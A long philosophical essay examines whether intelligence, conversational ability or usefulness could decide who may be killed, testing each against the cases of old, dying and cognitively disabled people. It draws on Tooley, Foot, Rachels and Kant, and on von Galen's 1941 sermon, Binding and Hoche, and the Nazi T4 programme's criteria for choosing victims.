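# Intelligence, conversation and usefulness as tests of who may be killed

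## What it means to be protected from being killed

Almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to kill a neighbour, but philosophers disagree about why. Some people hold that intelligence, the ability to converse or usefulness is what protects a being from being killed. The best-known reply is that an old, demented or dying person may have lost all three, yet few of us would conclude that we may kill her. To judge either the view or the reply, we need to know how strong this protection is and which ability people mean when they call someone intelligent or useful.

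### Moral status

*The Grounds of Moral Status*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a being as having moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, which gives others reasons to treat it in certain ways. Someone who smashes a neighbour's car wrongs the neighbour, not the car. A fingernail has no moral status, and nobody needs a reason to cut it off and throw it away. But most people think there is some reason to spare a dog pain for its own sake, whoever owns it and even if no one else would mind.

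There can also be reasons not to harm a being that don't depend on its moral status. Kant held that animals lack moral status but that we should still avoid cruelty to them, because it might lead us to mistreat human beings. One could similarly argue against killing a baby because it would devastate the parents or deprive another couple of the chance to adopt. These may be good reasons, but they concern the parents and the couple, so they do not show that the baby has moral status. A philosopher who denies that newborns have moral status can therefore still oppose killing them.

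Full moral status, the highest there is, consists mainly of a very strong presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or making it suffer. All beings with full moral status have it equally. This leads to the equal wrongness thesis, which holds that, other things being equal, killing one person is as wrong as killing another, whatever their age, intelligence or remaining years. Some philosophers add strong reasons to aid the being and to treat it fairly. A farmer sharing out feed among cows, which lack full moral status, need not worry about being fair to each one.

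On the usual understanding, only a narrow set of circumstances can override the presumption against killing, perhaps a threat to a very large number of lives, and even then there is something to regret. Saving one other person, or several, is not enough. Some considerations do not count against the presumption at all. If a man would enjoy killing his neighbour, his enjoyment is not even a weak reason to kill her.

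An English court, the Queen's Bench Division, upheld such a protection in 1884 in *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*. Thomas Dudley and Edwin Stephens, two seamen adrift in an open boat, had killed a boy named Richard Parker and fed on his body. The jury found that the men would probably have died otherwise, and that Parker, who was much weaker, would probably have died before them. The judges accepted that a man may kill an attacker to save himself, but Parker had attacked no one, and they ruled that the killing was murder. Lord Coleridge, who delivered the judgment, asked how anyone was to measure the comparative value of lives: by "strength, or intellect, or what?" He also granted that law and morality are not the same, so the case illustrates the moral claim but doesn't prove it.

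Below full moral status there may be lesser degrees. These could differ in the strength of the reasons against killing, with a very strong reason against killing an adult human being, a weaker one against killing a dog, and a very weak one against killing a fish. They could also differ in which reasons apply. Tooley (1972), in *Abortion and Infanticide*, thought it seriously wrong to torture a newborn kitten for an hour but not seriously wrong to kill one, and inferred that a kitten may have a right not to be tortured without having a right to life. If he is correct about the kitten, a being could fail a test for protection from being killed and still matter morally.

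Tooley also gave the word "person" a meaning that recurs in much of the later debate. For him, "X is a person" means that X has a serious moral right to life, and it implies nothing about X's biology. "Human being" usually means a member of the human species. He kept the two terms separate because, when they are treated as synonyms, anyone who calls a fetus a human being seems already to have granted it a right to life. Tooley himself argued that neither fetuses nor newborn babies are persons, and that some adult animals might be. Other writers use "person" for a being with the mental capacities that are supposed to confer full moral status. If those capacities turn out not to be what matters, a being could be a person in one sense but not the other.

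### The proposed tests

In ordinary speech, "intelligent" covers several abilities, and people who appeal to intelligence often mean something closer to self-awareness or the ability to reason about what to do. At least six tests need separating, and the examples show how a being might have one property but lack the next on the list.

- Usefulness is what a being contributes to others, as distinct from how well its own life goes. The yeast in a brewer's vat is useful, and solves no problems.
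- Intelligence, in the narrow sense, is skill at solving problems. A crow that works out how to get food from a tube has some of it, and may never consider whether getting the food is a good idea.
- Practical reason is the capacity to govern one's actions by reasoning about how to act. A woman with severe memory loss might put on a coat because it is raining, and give the rain as her reason, with hardly any sense of having a past or a future.
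- Self-awareness is awareness of oneself as a subject that continues through time. A man may keep it after a stroke that leaves him unable to speak or to follow speech.
- Conversational ability is the ability to follow what others say and to answer to the point. An imaginary Martian might do this fluently and never have an experience that felt good or bad.
- Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A newborn kitten has it, and has little or nothing of the other five.

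Some of these examples are open to challenge, especially the third, because philosophers dispute how practical reason and self-awareness are related. But the six properties at least differ in meaning, and an argument for one is not yet an argument for another. Usefulness differs most from the rest, because the bus driver can lose it overnight, without any change in her, if the school closes.

### What a test claims

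If someone says, "She can talk, so we must not kill her," they could mean that talking itself makes killing her wrong. Conversation would then be a criterion for being protected. They could also mean that talking shows she has a mind, and that having a mind makes killing her wrong. Conversation would then be evidence that she meets a different criterion. A nurse who asks an unresponsive patient to squeeze her hand is looking for evidence that he is conscious. She doesn't think that squeezing her hand is what gives him a right to live.

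The difference between a criterion and a sign of it matters most when the sign is missing, because the being may still meet the criterion and have whatever protection depends on it. Outside extreme cases such as anencephaly, in which a baby is born without the higher brain, it is very hard to infer from missing behaviour or brain activity that a mental capacity is missing too, and even direct assessments can overlook forms of thinking that do not involve speech. Partly for this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* discusses a group of people defined as lacking certain capacities, without assuming that any particular patient belongs to it. Tooley similarly separates the moral question of which properties give a being a right to life from the factual question of whether a given being has them. Better brain scans would help answer only the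 factual question.

A test can also be necessary, sufficient or both. If self-awareness is sufficient for full moral status, every self-aware being has that status, but other beings may have it too. If self-awareness is necessary, no being without it has full moral status. Tooley gives an example of a sufficient condition that most people would accept: nobody should enslave an organism that has experiences, can think and use language, and has harmed no one. This principle leaves open how we may treat a being that cannot use language. His own condition for a right to life is a necessary one. A being must have the concept of a self as a continuing subject of experiences and believe that it is such a self. This condition excludes any being that doesn't meet it, and Tooley uses it to reach his conclusion about newborn babies.

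"She is protected because she is intelligent" could mean that intelligence is sufficient for protection or that it is necessary. As a sufficient condition, it excludes nobody from protection. If it is necessary, a person who loses her intelligence also loses her protection, so an objection about old people and people with dementia applies only to that version. The sufficient version does not explain why infants or people with severe cognitive disabilities are protected, so their protection has to come from somewhere else.

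Accounts that base moral status on a capacity differ over whether having more of it raises a being's status. On a threshold view, all beings with enough of the capacity have the same status. John Rawls compared them to the points inside a circle, which are all equally inside although some lie nearer the edge. On a scalar view, status rises with the amount, so if the capacity is intelligence, a brilliant neighbour has a stronger right not to be killed than an average one. This conflicts with the belief that differences in intelligence do not affect the equal basic status of human beings, which Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, counts among the platitudes that nearly everyone affirms. Threshold views fit the platitude, but their defenders have to explain why a small difference at the cut-off should matter so much and a large one above it not at all.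 Mary Anne Warren combines the two views by letting status vary in degree among lesser beings while giving every moral agent the same full status.

### Killing, letting die and choosing whom to save

A person can be protected from being killed without having a claim to be kept alive. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, illustrated this with two medical cases. In one, a patient will die without a massive dose of a scarce drug, and five other patients arrive who each need a fifth of that dose. We would give the drug to the five, with regret. In the other, doctors could save several patients by killing one man and making a serum from his body. Most of us think the doctors may not do this, although here too one person would die and several would be saved. Foot explained that in the drug case we choose between aiding one person and aiding others, while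 in the serum case we would injure one man to aid others, and the duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to aid. It is stricter even than the duty to feed one's own children, since a parent may not commit murder to get them food.

Rachels (1975) argued in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. He described two men who will each inherit a fortune if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but he sees the boy slip, hit his head and fall face down in the water, and does nothing while he drowns. Rachels thought Jones acted no better than Smith. Since the cases differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die, he concluded that this difference does not matter morally in itself. If most real killings are worse than most real cases of letting die, he argued, that is because of motives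 and other circumstances.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reviews several objections to the argument. Shelly Kagan objects to the inference, because a factor may make no difference in one pair of cases and a large difference in another. Warren Quinn thinks the example tests the wrong thing. He claims that killing is much harder to justify than letting die, which is compatible with an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die being equally bad. He compares the right to keep the police out of one's home with the right to keep out ordinary citizens. The right against the police is easier to override, but an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than one by a citizen. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, side with Rachels here, and almost all their opponents side with Foot and Quinn.

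Our choices about whom to rescue are an unreliable guide to a being's moral status. Suppose one can carry either a woman or a rabbit out of a fire. There is a stronger reason to save the woman, but that doesn't show that she has higher status. Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan both hold, on quite different grounds, that death is very bad for an ordinary adult human being and not very bad for most animals. If so, the woman has far more to lose, and that alone could explain the stronger reason even if she and the rabbit had the same status. (McMahan does think their status differs, but he needs further grounds for it.) Special ties can also change how wrong an act is without changing anyone's status. A parent who kills his own child may do something worse than if he had killed a stranger's, but nobody infers that the two children differ in moral status.

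Hospitals make choices of this sort explicitly. Protocols in *COVID-19 Pandemic and Its Impact on Neurosurgery Practice in Malaysia*, which covers March to August 2020, gave frontline health workers priority for tests, intensive-care beds and vaccines, "not because they are more worthy" but because they were hard to replace and others depended on their work. Under these protocols, usefulness decides who gets a bed, but it does not follow that a surgeon may kill a retired patient to free one, or that the retired patient matters less.

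### Weighing interests without status

Utilitarians reject the assumption, made in the discussion so far, that a being's status limits what others may do to it for the sake of a larger gain. They hold that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall. For them, a being counts because it has interests, such as an interest in avoiding pain, and counting means having those interests included in the total. This is often called moral considerability. It varies with the number, strength and character of a being's interests, and a being can have it while owing nothing to anyone, as a baby does. Singer's version, the principle of equal consideration of interests, gives like interests equal weight whoever has them. Persson explains in *A Basis for (Interspecies) Equality* that Singer derives this principle from his utilitarianism. Persson himself argues that whatever justifies equality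 among human beings might also justify equality between species.

Giving equal weight to like interests makes killing a rabbit as bad as killing a neighbour only if the rabbit's interest in going on living is like the neighbour's. Carruthers notes in *Utilitarianism and the Harm of Killing* that some utilitarians, including Singer, treat the killing of animals quite differently from their suffering.

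For an act utilitarian, who applies the calculation to each act separately, the only reason against killing the neighbour is what she and others would lose by her death. If killing her would produce enough welfare elsewhere to outweigh that loss, the act utilitarian favours killing her. Such a theorist needs neither "moral status" nor "rights", although she might still recommend that we act as though every human being had full moral status, because denying it to some would cause a great deal of misery. Non-utilitarians hold that the reasons against killing the neighbour come before any such calculation, and that anyone who ignores them wrongs her in particular. McMahan discusses one mixed position, on which the overall good determines how we may treat beings of lesser status, but not whether we may kill a being with full status.

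Doubts about the notion of status also come from outside utilitarianism. The philosopher Benjamin Sachs argues that talk of status is unnecessary and confusing, since the real dispute is about which attributes ground which rights, and we could argue about that directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on cognitive disability concedes that such talk may obscure more often than it enlightens, but still finds it useful in some ways. Two theories can agree about which beings have full moral status and still disagree about what that status forbids. For example, one might rule out ever using such a being merely as a means, while the other allows it in certain emergencies.

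## The argument from the old and the dying

Someone who makes usefulness, intelligence or conversation a condition of protection faces a short argument, in which X stands for whichever property the test names:

1. A being has protection from killing only if it has X.
2. Some old or dying people lack X.
3. So we may kill those people.
4. We may not kill them.
5. So X is not required for protection.

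Steps 1 and 2 imply step 3, which contradicts step 4, so at least one of steps 1, 2 and 4 must be false. A person who is surer of 2 and 4 than of 1 should give up 1. This is a reductio, an argument that rejects a principle because it implies something unacceptable.

As worded, step 3 goes a little too far, because an old man might lack any protection of his own while his daughter's grief still gave us a reason not to kill him. The first two premises show only that nothing about the man himself rules out killing him, and step 4 has to be the claim that something about him does. Readers can check whether they believe step 4 by imagining an old man whose death nobody would mourn. Most people think it would be just as wrong to kill him.

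The argument shows only that a being can have protection without X. X might still be enough for protection, and the argument does not establish what does protect the old man.

A critic of the usefulness test needs an example of someone who contributes little or nothing to others, such as a retired bus driver of 85 who now depends on a carer. She may be as sharp as ever, so a critic of the intelligence test needs a different example, such as a man with advanced dementia who can no longer work out how to put on his coat. A critic of the conversation test needs someone who cannot follow a question or cannot answer it, which could be the same man or a patient who cannot speak after a stroke.

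### Bishop von Galen's sermon

A famous version of the argument against usefulness as a test comes from Nazi Germany. On 3 August 1941, Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, attacked the state's secret programme for killing people with mental and physical disabilities (*Sermon in St. Lambert's in Münster*, 1941). He had learned that hospitals and homes in Westphalia were listing patients as "unproductive members of the national community", and that the first group had left the Marienthal hospital, near Münster, that week. He told the congregation that he had reported the plan to the state prosecutor and the chief of police as intended murder, but had heard of no action from either.

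According to von Galen, the officials were treating the patients like an old machine that no longer works, a horse that has gone incurably lame or a cow that gives no milk. He said the machine goes on the scrapheap, and left his listeners to infer what happens to the horse and the cow. He accepted treating machines and animals this way because he thought their sole function was to serve mankind, but he objected that the patients were human beings. He asked whether he and his listeners had "the right to live only so long as we are productive".

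He then argued that if we may kill the unproductive, we may also kill workers who lost their health in industry, soldiers who come home as invalids, and all of us once we are old and infirm. One of his examples was a 55-year-old farmer at Marienthal who had suffered for years from a mental disturbance. The man was always happy to see his relatives, and his wife and a son on leave from the front had visited him two weeks earlier. Nothing in the sermon suggests that the farmer could no longer speak, so his case counts against the usefulness test but not against a test of conversation.

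Gołaszewski (2009), in *Nec laudibus, nec timore*, argues that von Galen reached a wide public because he relied on law and plausibility more than on explicit theology. By stressing productivity, he turned what had looked like a question about a marginal group into one about everybody. But the sermon also rests heavily on the commandment against killing. Von Galen believed that killing the patients was wrong regardless of the consequences for others, but even a listener who cared little about mental patients could follow the argument about soldiers and old age.

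Some old people already feared that the killing of disabled people would extend to them. On 13 August 1941 the Bishop of Limburg, Dr Hilfrich, wrote to the Reich Minister of Justice about killings at an institution in Hadamar. His letter, printed in German History in Documents and Images, describes schoolchildren who called the bus that brought the victims "the murder-box". It also says that old people were begging not to go to a state hospital, because they expected to be the next "useless eaters" after the "feeble-minded". The bishop was passing on common talk and named no speaker. His letter is good evidence that people near Hadamar had this fear, but it does not show that officials planned to kill the old as such. The fear did have some basis, since the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum notes in *German Bishop Condemns The Killing Of People With Disabilities* that the programme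 took victims from nursing homes for the chronically ill and aged as well as from mental institutions.

The regime took the sermon seriously. In correspondence printed with the *Excerpt from Bishop von Galen's Sermon* (1941), a propaganda official called the bishop's conduct treason and claimed that von Galen had accused the state of murdering wounded soldiers. The official had mistaken a conditional argument for a report of fact. Von Galen had said that if we may remove unproductive people by force, then disabled soldiers are in danger too. Another official, Tiessler, proposed hanging the bishop. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, replied that only Hitler could decide this, and worried that the regime would lose the support of Münster, and perhaps of all Westphalia, for the rest of the war.

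Von Galen went unpunished, but the regime persecuted several lower-ranking priests who read his sermon from their pulpits. On 24 August Hitler ordered a halt to the centrally run programme, which by its own count had killed 70,273 people at six gassing sites. The museum's *“Euthanasia” Killings* describes the order as partly a response to von Galen's protest. The killing continued by starvation, lethal injection and the withholding of treatment. USHMM puts the number of people with disabilities killed from 1939 to 1945 at 250,000 or more, including those gassed.

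Von Galen did not extend his criticism to the racial war in the East. On 14 September 1941, six weeks after the sermon, he wrote a letter endorsing Hitler's war against "Judeo-Bolshevism". The letter does not affect whether his argument against the usefulness test is sound, but anyone who cites him in support of equal protection for all human beings should know about it.

### Consistency and prediction

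Von Galen's sermon contains two arguments that are easy to confuse, one about what the principle permits and the other about what could happen next. In the German text that Gołaszewski quotes, once people have the right to kill the unproductive, the murder of all unproductive people is permitted "grundsätzlich", or in principle. One English version of von Galen (1941) keeps this sense with "as a matter of principle". Another has "the way is open" for such murders, which sounds more like a forecast. Von Galen makes his forecast in the next sentence, warning that a single secret order could extend the procedure from mental patients to people with tuberculosis, the infirm old and disabled soldiers.

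*Living on a Slippery Slope* (LaFollette, 2005) distinguishes consistency arguments from slippery-slope arguments. Someone making a consistency argument rejects the reason given for one act because the same reason would justify a second act that is immoral. In von Galen's case, the reason is that the patients are unproductive, which would equally justify killing a retired farmer. Someone making a slippery-slope argument instead predicts that the first act will probably lead to the second through a series of small, similar steps.

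A consistency argument fails if there is a relevant difference between the two acts, while a slippery-slope argument fails if the first act would not lead to the second. If the Nazi state had given a reliable guarantee never to kill a pensioner or a soldier, von Galen's prediction would have failed. His point about the principle would still have stood, because the officials would have had to explain why being unproductive justified killing a patient and not a pensioner.

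According to LaFollette, someone making a slippery-slope argument also grants, at least for the sake of argument, that the first act is permissible by itself. Von Galen did not grant this. He called the killing of the patients murder, and his objection was not only that others might be killed next.

The prediction, unlike the consistency argument, depends on how people make judgements, and psychology gives it some support. The survey *Slippery Slope Arguments* describes an experiment in which people judged, from the number of animal species in an area, whether it deserved a special status for natural beauty. A significant number of those who had decided against their area changed their minds when they learned that an area with a similar number of species had received the status. If moral judgements work in the same way, accepting one kind of killing could make similar kinds easier to accept.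 However, the experiment measured similarity by counting species, and there is no comparable number for how closely a pensioner resembles a mental patient.

Critics of the intelligence test should avoid a third form of argument, inferring from a vague boundary that the cases at either end are alike. A woman with dementia loses her abilities gradually, and no single day separates having enough intelligence from having too little. That doesn't show that if we must not kill her on the first day, we must not kill her on the last. Similarly, a speed limit of 28 or 32 miles per hour might save as many lives as one of 30, but not all speeds are equally safe. The critic has to start from the last day and argue directly that killing her then would be wrong.

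### Eight cases

The table treats each test as a necessary condition and applies it to what the being can do now. Usefulness covers work and practical help, and intelligence means only skill at solving problems.

| Case | Useful? | Intelligent? | Can converse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | No | Hardly at all | No |
| Lucid retired 85-year-old | Often not very | Yes | Yes |
| Lucid person with terminal cancer | Usually little or not at all | Yes | Yes |
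| Person with advanced dementia | No | Very little | Little or not at all |
| Conscious person with profound congenital cognitive disability | Usually not | Very little | No |
| Aware but unresponsive patient | No | Yes, but nobody can see it | No |
| Pig | Yes, chiefly as meat | To some degree | No |
| Chatbot | Yes | Yes, at many tasks | Yes |

Dying people are a clear counterexample to the usefulness test, because terminal illness usually ends a person's working life and may leave her needing constant care. They are a poor counterexample to the intelligence test unless the illness has also damaged their minds. A woman dying of cancer may solve crosswords and argue with her visitors until her last days. Old age is similar, since people who retire lose their jobs but keep most of the abilities that the intelligence test measures.

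If company and affection counted as contributions, some of these people would pass the usefulness test, since many retired people give plenty of both. But one counterexample is enough for premise 2, and the old man with no family or friends would still fail the test.

Step 4 is also more secure in some rows of the table than in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a commonsense view, widespread among non-philosophers, that infants and people with severe cognitive impairments have the same full moral status as other adults. There is no such consensus about human beings who are incapable of consciousness, which is why the table specifies a conscious person and an aware patient. Some philosophers dispute the commonsense view, but hardly any would deny that a lucid 85-year-old has full moral status. The argument is therefore strongest against the usefulness test, because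 against the intelligence and conversation tests it has to rely on people whose status some philosophers question.

The unresponsive patient is intelligent, since he understands the nurse and could solve a problem in his head, but he can't converse with her. He lacks protection only if conversation is itself the criterion for protection, rather than just evidence of a mind.

A pig's usefulness is mostly a reason to kill it, so being useful protects a being only when others gain more from keeping it alive. The pig does better than the newborn on intelligence. The argument from marginal cases begins from comparisons like this one, and concerns mental capacities that would exclude all other animals if protection required them. The chatbot passes all three tests, while the newborn passes none. Someone who thinks passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient need not protect the chatbot, because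 it may lack something else that protection requires. But anyone who thinks passing is both necessary and sufficient must protect the chatbot and leave the newborn unprotected.

### Ways of escaping the argument

A defender of one of the tests can give up premise 1 and claim only that X is sufficient for protection. This answers the argument completely, but the test can no longer exclude anyone. People often appeal to intelligence or speech to explain why we may kill pigs and not people, but the weaker claim cannot explain this. If the man with dementia could be protected on another ground, so could the pig. To explain why only one of them is, the defender needs a second criterion, and most of the dispute will then be about that criterion.

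A different response keeps premise 1 but also counts past usefulness. Many retired people, injured workers and disabled soldiers have given years of service, and it seems shameful to discard them afterwards. Von Galen encouraged this thought by speaking of workers who had sacrificed their health to production. But counting past service would not protect a newborn or someone disabled from birth, so the amended test would still have condemned many of the patients he was trying to save. It also changes the reason for protection from usefulness to something like gratitude, and the thanks an old woman's former passengers owe her are an odd reason why a stranger must not kill her.

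A defender of the intelligence test could similarly say that a person who loses the capacity keeps her protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this view as possible but says it is unclear how to defend it. The view again leaves out people who never had the capacity.

One could also concede that some human beings lack full moral status and still recommend a rule that treats everyone as though they had it. The encyclopedia entry lists several bad effects that such a rule might prevent. If officials could decide who has enough intelligence, they would set different thresholds and wrongly exclude people who have full moral status. A simple rule that covers every human being is much harder to misapply. People who got used to killing patients with dementia might also become more willing to kill others. Von Galen warned that patients would stop trusting their doctors and that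 suspicion would spread within families.

These are serious reasons, and a law based on them might protect a man with dementia as firmly as a law based on his own status. But they all concern the interests of other people, so they would not seem to count against a doctor who could kill him without anyone ever finding out and who would never do anything like it again. A supporter of the law can reply that no one can count on such secrecy, so the law should have no exceptions. This is a good defence of the law, but it implies that a doctor who broke it would wrong everyone who relies on it and not the man he killed.

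Jeff McMahan considers, without endorsing it, a more self-interested argument for the rule, which is that it would ensure that others treat us well if we become impaired ourselves. This argument applies well to old age and dementia, since almost anyone might come to need the protection. It gives us much less reason to protect newborns or people with congenital disabilities, because no adult can become either.

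Christopher Morris and Peter Carruthers offer another defence, based on contractualism, the view that moral rules are those people could reasonably agree to live by. They argue that a person may reasonably refuse any agreement that gives too little status to her children or others she cares about, including those with severe cognitive impairments. Philosophers dispute whether this argument provides reasons to protect impaired people for their own sake. The man nobody cares about is again the hard case, because he has no one to refuse on his behalf.

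Finally, a defender can accept step 3 and reject step 4. As *Slippery Slope Arguments* points out, an argument that two cases are alike works in either direction. If being unproductive can't justify killing the patient without also justifying killing the pensioner, one could conclude without contradiction that both killings are permissible. The argument therefore depends on how confident we are in step 4.

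History gives some reason to be careful about step 4. LaFollette recalls that Mary Wollstonecraft's *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* appeared in 1792 and that Thomas Taylor published a parody of it the same year. Taylor wanted to show that if women had rights, animals would have them too, which most readers then found ludicrous. LaFollette observes that few people find the idea ludicrous today, even if they think it is mistaken. Taylor's readers were sure of his equivalent of step 4, but their certainty was poor evidence that it was true.

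But our conviction about the old differs from that of Taylor's readers, for whom it was convenient to think that women and animals had no rights. Most of us think that we may not kill people who need years of expensive care, even though it would often be convenient to think that we may. Self-interest does not fully explain this belief, since we also hold it about people with congenital disabilities, and an adult born without such a disability will never have one. Anyone who accepts step 3 for the usefulness test would also have to tell a lucid woman of 85, who understands the proposal and objects to it, that she no longer has a right to live. Defenders of the intelligence test would not have to say this to her, but they would have to say it about the man with advanced dementia, and his inability to object is no evidence that they are right.

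## Usefulness to others

The usefulness test would have a problem even if nobody grew old, because a person's usefulness depends on what other people need. If a doctor who treats only one disease discovers a vaccine against it, the most useful work of her life makes her less useful afterwards, and the test then gives her less protection from being killed. What other people need may also be bad. A dictator needs informers, and the test would protect an informer better than the people he betrays.

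A deeper problem is that a nurse's usefulness seems to be a reason to protect her only if her patients matter. If they matter only because they are useful to others, we have to ask why those others matter, and so on. Unless somebody matters for a reason other than usefulness, everyone's value depends on everyone else's, as in a factory whose machines only make spare parts for one another. A defender of the test could say that some group, perhaps the nation, matters for its own sake and that individuals matter only as far as they serve it. But then usefulness isn't the basic criterion, and the defender has to explain why the nation matters if none of its members matter for their own sake.

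### Price and dignity

Immanuel Kant drew the distinction behind this objection in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Something has a price if an equivalent can replace it, and dignity if it is above all price and so has no equivalent. Kant thought that skill and diligence at work have a price, and that wit and a lively imagination have a kind of price too, since we value them for the pleasure they give us. In his view, only morality, and humanity so far as it is capable of morality, has dignity.

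Suppose a man has operated a newspaper's typesetting machine for thirty years when the paper switches to computers, and nobody will pay for his skill anymore. The price of his skill has fallen to nothing, but according to Kant his dignity is unchanged, because he can still act on moral principles. The newspaper may scrap the machine and perhaps dismiss the man, but it may not kill him. It also didn't wrong him simply by using his skill. Kant's rule forbids treating a person *merely* as a means, and an employer who pays fairly and respects a worker's choices doesn't do that.

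Kant's distinction explains why the typesetter is still protected, but it doesn't settle who else is. A newborn and a man with advanced dementia seem to lack the capacity for morality, so protecting them requires either a different ground or a more generous reading of Kant's. A sceptic could also object that Kant merely asserts that people have dignity. The question about the nurse's patients gives Kant some support, because it shows that someone has to matter apart from their usefulness, but it doesn't show that everyone does or that everyone matters equally.

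Contribution may still matter in other parts of morality. John Rawls based his theory of justice on an imagined agreement among people who cooperate in a society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he left people with physical disabilities out of this agreement because he assumed they were not fully cooperating members. Some philosophers think this conflicts with treating disabled people as moral equals. But Rawls was asking how to share the benefits of cooperation, and he did not argue that people who contribute less have a weaker claim not to be killed.

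### Binding and Hoche

In Germany, some academics connected usefulness with killing well before the Nazis took power. *The debate about the »annihilation of life unworthy of life«* traces the demand for legal euthanasia to Adolf Jost, a philosophy student who in 1895 appealed both to compassion for the seriously ill and to the lack of benefit in their lives. The jurist Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche (1920) went further in *Permitting the Destruction of Life Unworthy of Living*, asking whether some human lives have permanently lost all value, both for the people living them and for society. Binding asked readers to picture a battlefield covered with dead young men and, next to it, an asylum with carefully tended patients. He called the patients' lives "not only absolutely worthless, but even of negative value".

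The second German edition, Binding and Hoche's *Die Freigabe der Vernichtung lebensunwerten Lebens* (1922), contains Binding's full proposal. He had three groups in mind:

- People with a fatal illness or wound who understand their situation and urgently want to die, such as patients with incurable cancer.
- People with what he called incurable idiocy, either from birth or as the last stage of a disease, who in his view have no will either to live or to die.
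- Mentally healthy people whom a grave injury, for example, has left unconscious, and who would wake only to terrible misery.

Where there was time, patients who wanted to die could apply for permission themselves, and relatives or guardians would have to apply for those with "idiocy". A physician, a psychiatrist and a lawyer would then all have to agree. Nobody would be obliged to carry out the killing, and a mother could veto the killing of her child if she took over the care or paid for it. Binding also insisted on respecting the will to live of even the sickest and most useless people, and he ruled out killing a mentally disabled person who was happy.

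So Binding did not hold that being useless is enough to make killing permissible. For the patients who ask to die, usefulness hardly matters to him. He considers a dying man whose pension supports his family, and says the family may not stop him from having his wish. His case for killing the people with "idiocy" is different, because there he says they are a terrible burden on their relatives and on society, and that their deaths would leave no gap except perhaps in the feelings of a mother or a faithful nurse.

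To measure the burden, Hoche asked the German institutions what they spent and arrived at an average of 1,300 marks a year for each such patient. He estimated that the institutions housed 20,000 to 30,000 of them and assumed that each would live for 50 years. He did not give a total, but his figures imply 26 to 39 million marks a year, or 1.3 to 1.95 billion over the patients' lifetimes. He also counted the labour of thousands of carers, whom he thought the country needed elsewhere. He called the patients "dead weight existences" and compared defeated Germany to a difficult expedition that had no room for people of half or quarter strength.

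Taken alone, the cost argument would also justify killing disabled soldiers and most pensioners. Hoche avoided this conclusion with his notion of "mental death". He defined a mentally dead person as someone who produces nothing, depends completely on others, cannot form clear ideas, feelings or intentions and, most importantly, has no self-awareness. He inferred that such a person cannot make any claim to life, so killing her violates no such claim. He promised that doctors would always go on caring for physically disabled people who were not mentally dead. He counted the final stage of senile dementia as mental death, but thought a different standard should apply to people who had lost their minds late in life, because their families remembered them with love and gratitude.

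Hoche's arguments from mental death and from the cost of care are hard to combine. If mental death removes a person's protection against being killed, the cost of her care is irrelevant to whether killing her wrongs her. If cost removes that protection, there is no principled reason to spare an expensive patient who is still self-aware. In practice, mental death determines who is killed, and cost is the motive for killing them. The inference from mental death is also weak, because a newborn cannot make a claim to life either, and most people think that killing a newborn wrongs it.

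Binding's half is also inconsistent. He required that every permitted killing be a deliverance for the person killed, yet he admitted that people with "idiocy" do not find their lives unbearable. Hoche added to the problem by arguing that pity for the people he called "mentally dead" is a mistake, because they do not suffer. If both men were right about these patients, killing them would deliver other people from a burden and do nothing for the patients.

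They also disagreed about mistakes. Hoche claimed that doctors could identify the mentally dead with complete certainty. Binding conceded that the authorities might sometimes permit the killing of someone who could have recovered, but he said that humanity loses so many of its members through error that one more or less hardly counts. In saying this, he stopped treating the victim as someone with a claim of her own, even though his safeguards were supposed to protect that claim.

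Hoche revealed a similar attitude in a story from his time as a young hospital doctor. A child with a rare brain disease was within a day of death, and the father wanted to take him home, which would have prevented an autopsy. Hoche was tempted to give the child a fatal dose of morphine first, but decided that his own scientific curiosity was not a good enough reason. He then said that if the autopsy had promised knowledge that would later save many lives, the answer "from a higher standpoint" would have been yes, which would have made the child's usefulness to others the reason for killing him.

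### How the Nazi programme chose its victims

According to Facing History & Ourselves' *Attitudes toward Life and Death*, most Germans in 1920 rejected the idea that society's needs should decide who lives, but it attracted a growing number, including Hitler. The programme that von Galen attacked, now known as Aktion T4, went far beyond Binding's proposal. No one asked whether the patients wanted to live. Families did not apply for the killings, and officials sent them false accounts of how their relatives had died.

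Institutions across Germany had to fill in a registration form for each patient who had schizophrenia, epilepsy or severe mental disability and could do no work or only "mechanical" work, and for anyone who had been in an institution for more than five years. German History in Documents and Images reproduces one of these forms, on which staff had to describe the patient's productivity in detail and enter her race, citizenship and family medical history. Psychiatrists working for the programme then decided, usually from the form alone, whether she would die. In most cases the regime skipped this procedure for Jewish patients and killed them because of their descent, whatever work they could do.

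About 30,000 medical files of the more than 70,000 people gassed were found in the early 1990s in the former archives of the East German secret police, which allowed historians to compare the official criteria with the actual choices. *Exclusion of adults*, from the website of the Berlin memorial to the victims, identifies work performance as a decisive criterion. Patients who could work productively and without supervision were the most likely to survive. Those who could only pluck horsehair, weave mats or glue bags were in particular danger, as were bedridden patients and those whom staff found disruptive. Whether an illness was hereditary made no practical difference, although the regime talked constantly about heredity.

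In a preliminary sample of 185 files, which is too small to represent all the victims, about a third of the people did no work and needed a great deal of care. Nearly half were quiet or did simple mechanical work. Some 5 per cent did work that even their institutions regarded as productive, and the programme killed them anyway. Being useful therefore improved a patient's chances but did not guarantee her survival. Officials decided what counted as useful. Institutions had long used patients' labour to cut costs, so a woman who glued bags was of some use to the hospital, but the officials who read her form did not consider that enough.

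The gassings did not mainly target old people. At first officials could defer disabled veterans and patients whose illness was due to old age, and only 4 of the 180 people in the sample with a recorded diagnosis had a mental disorder of old age. But after the official halt, the victims also included residents of old people's homes. The Stiftung Gedenkstätten Sachsen-Anhalt, which runs memorial sites in eastern Germany, lists old people's homes and military hospitals among the places the victims came from, and describes the victims as above all unable to work.

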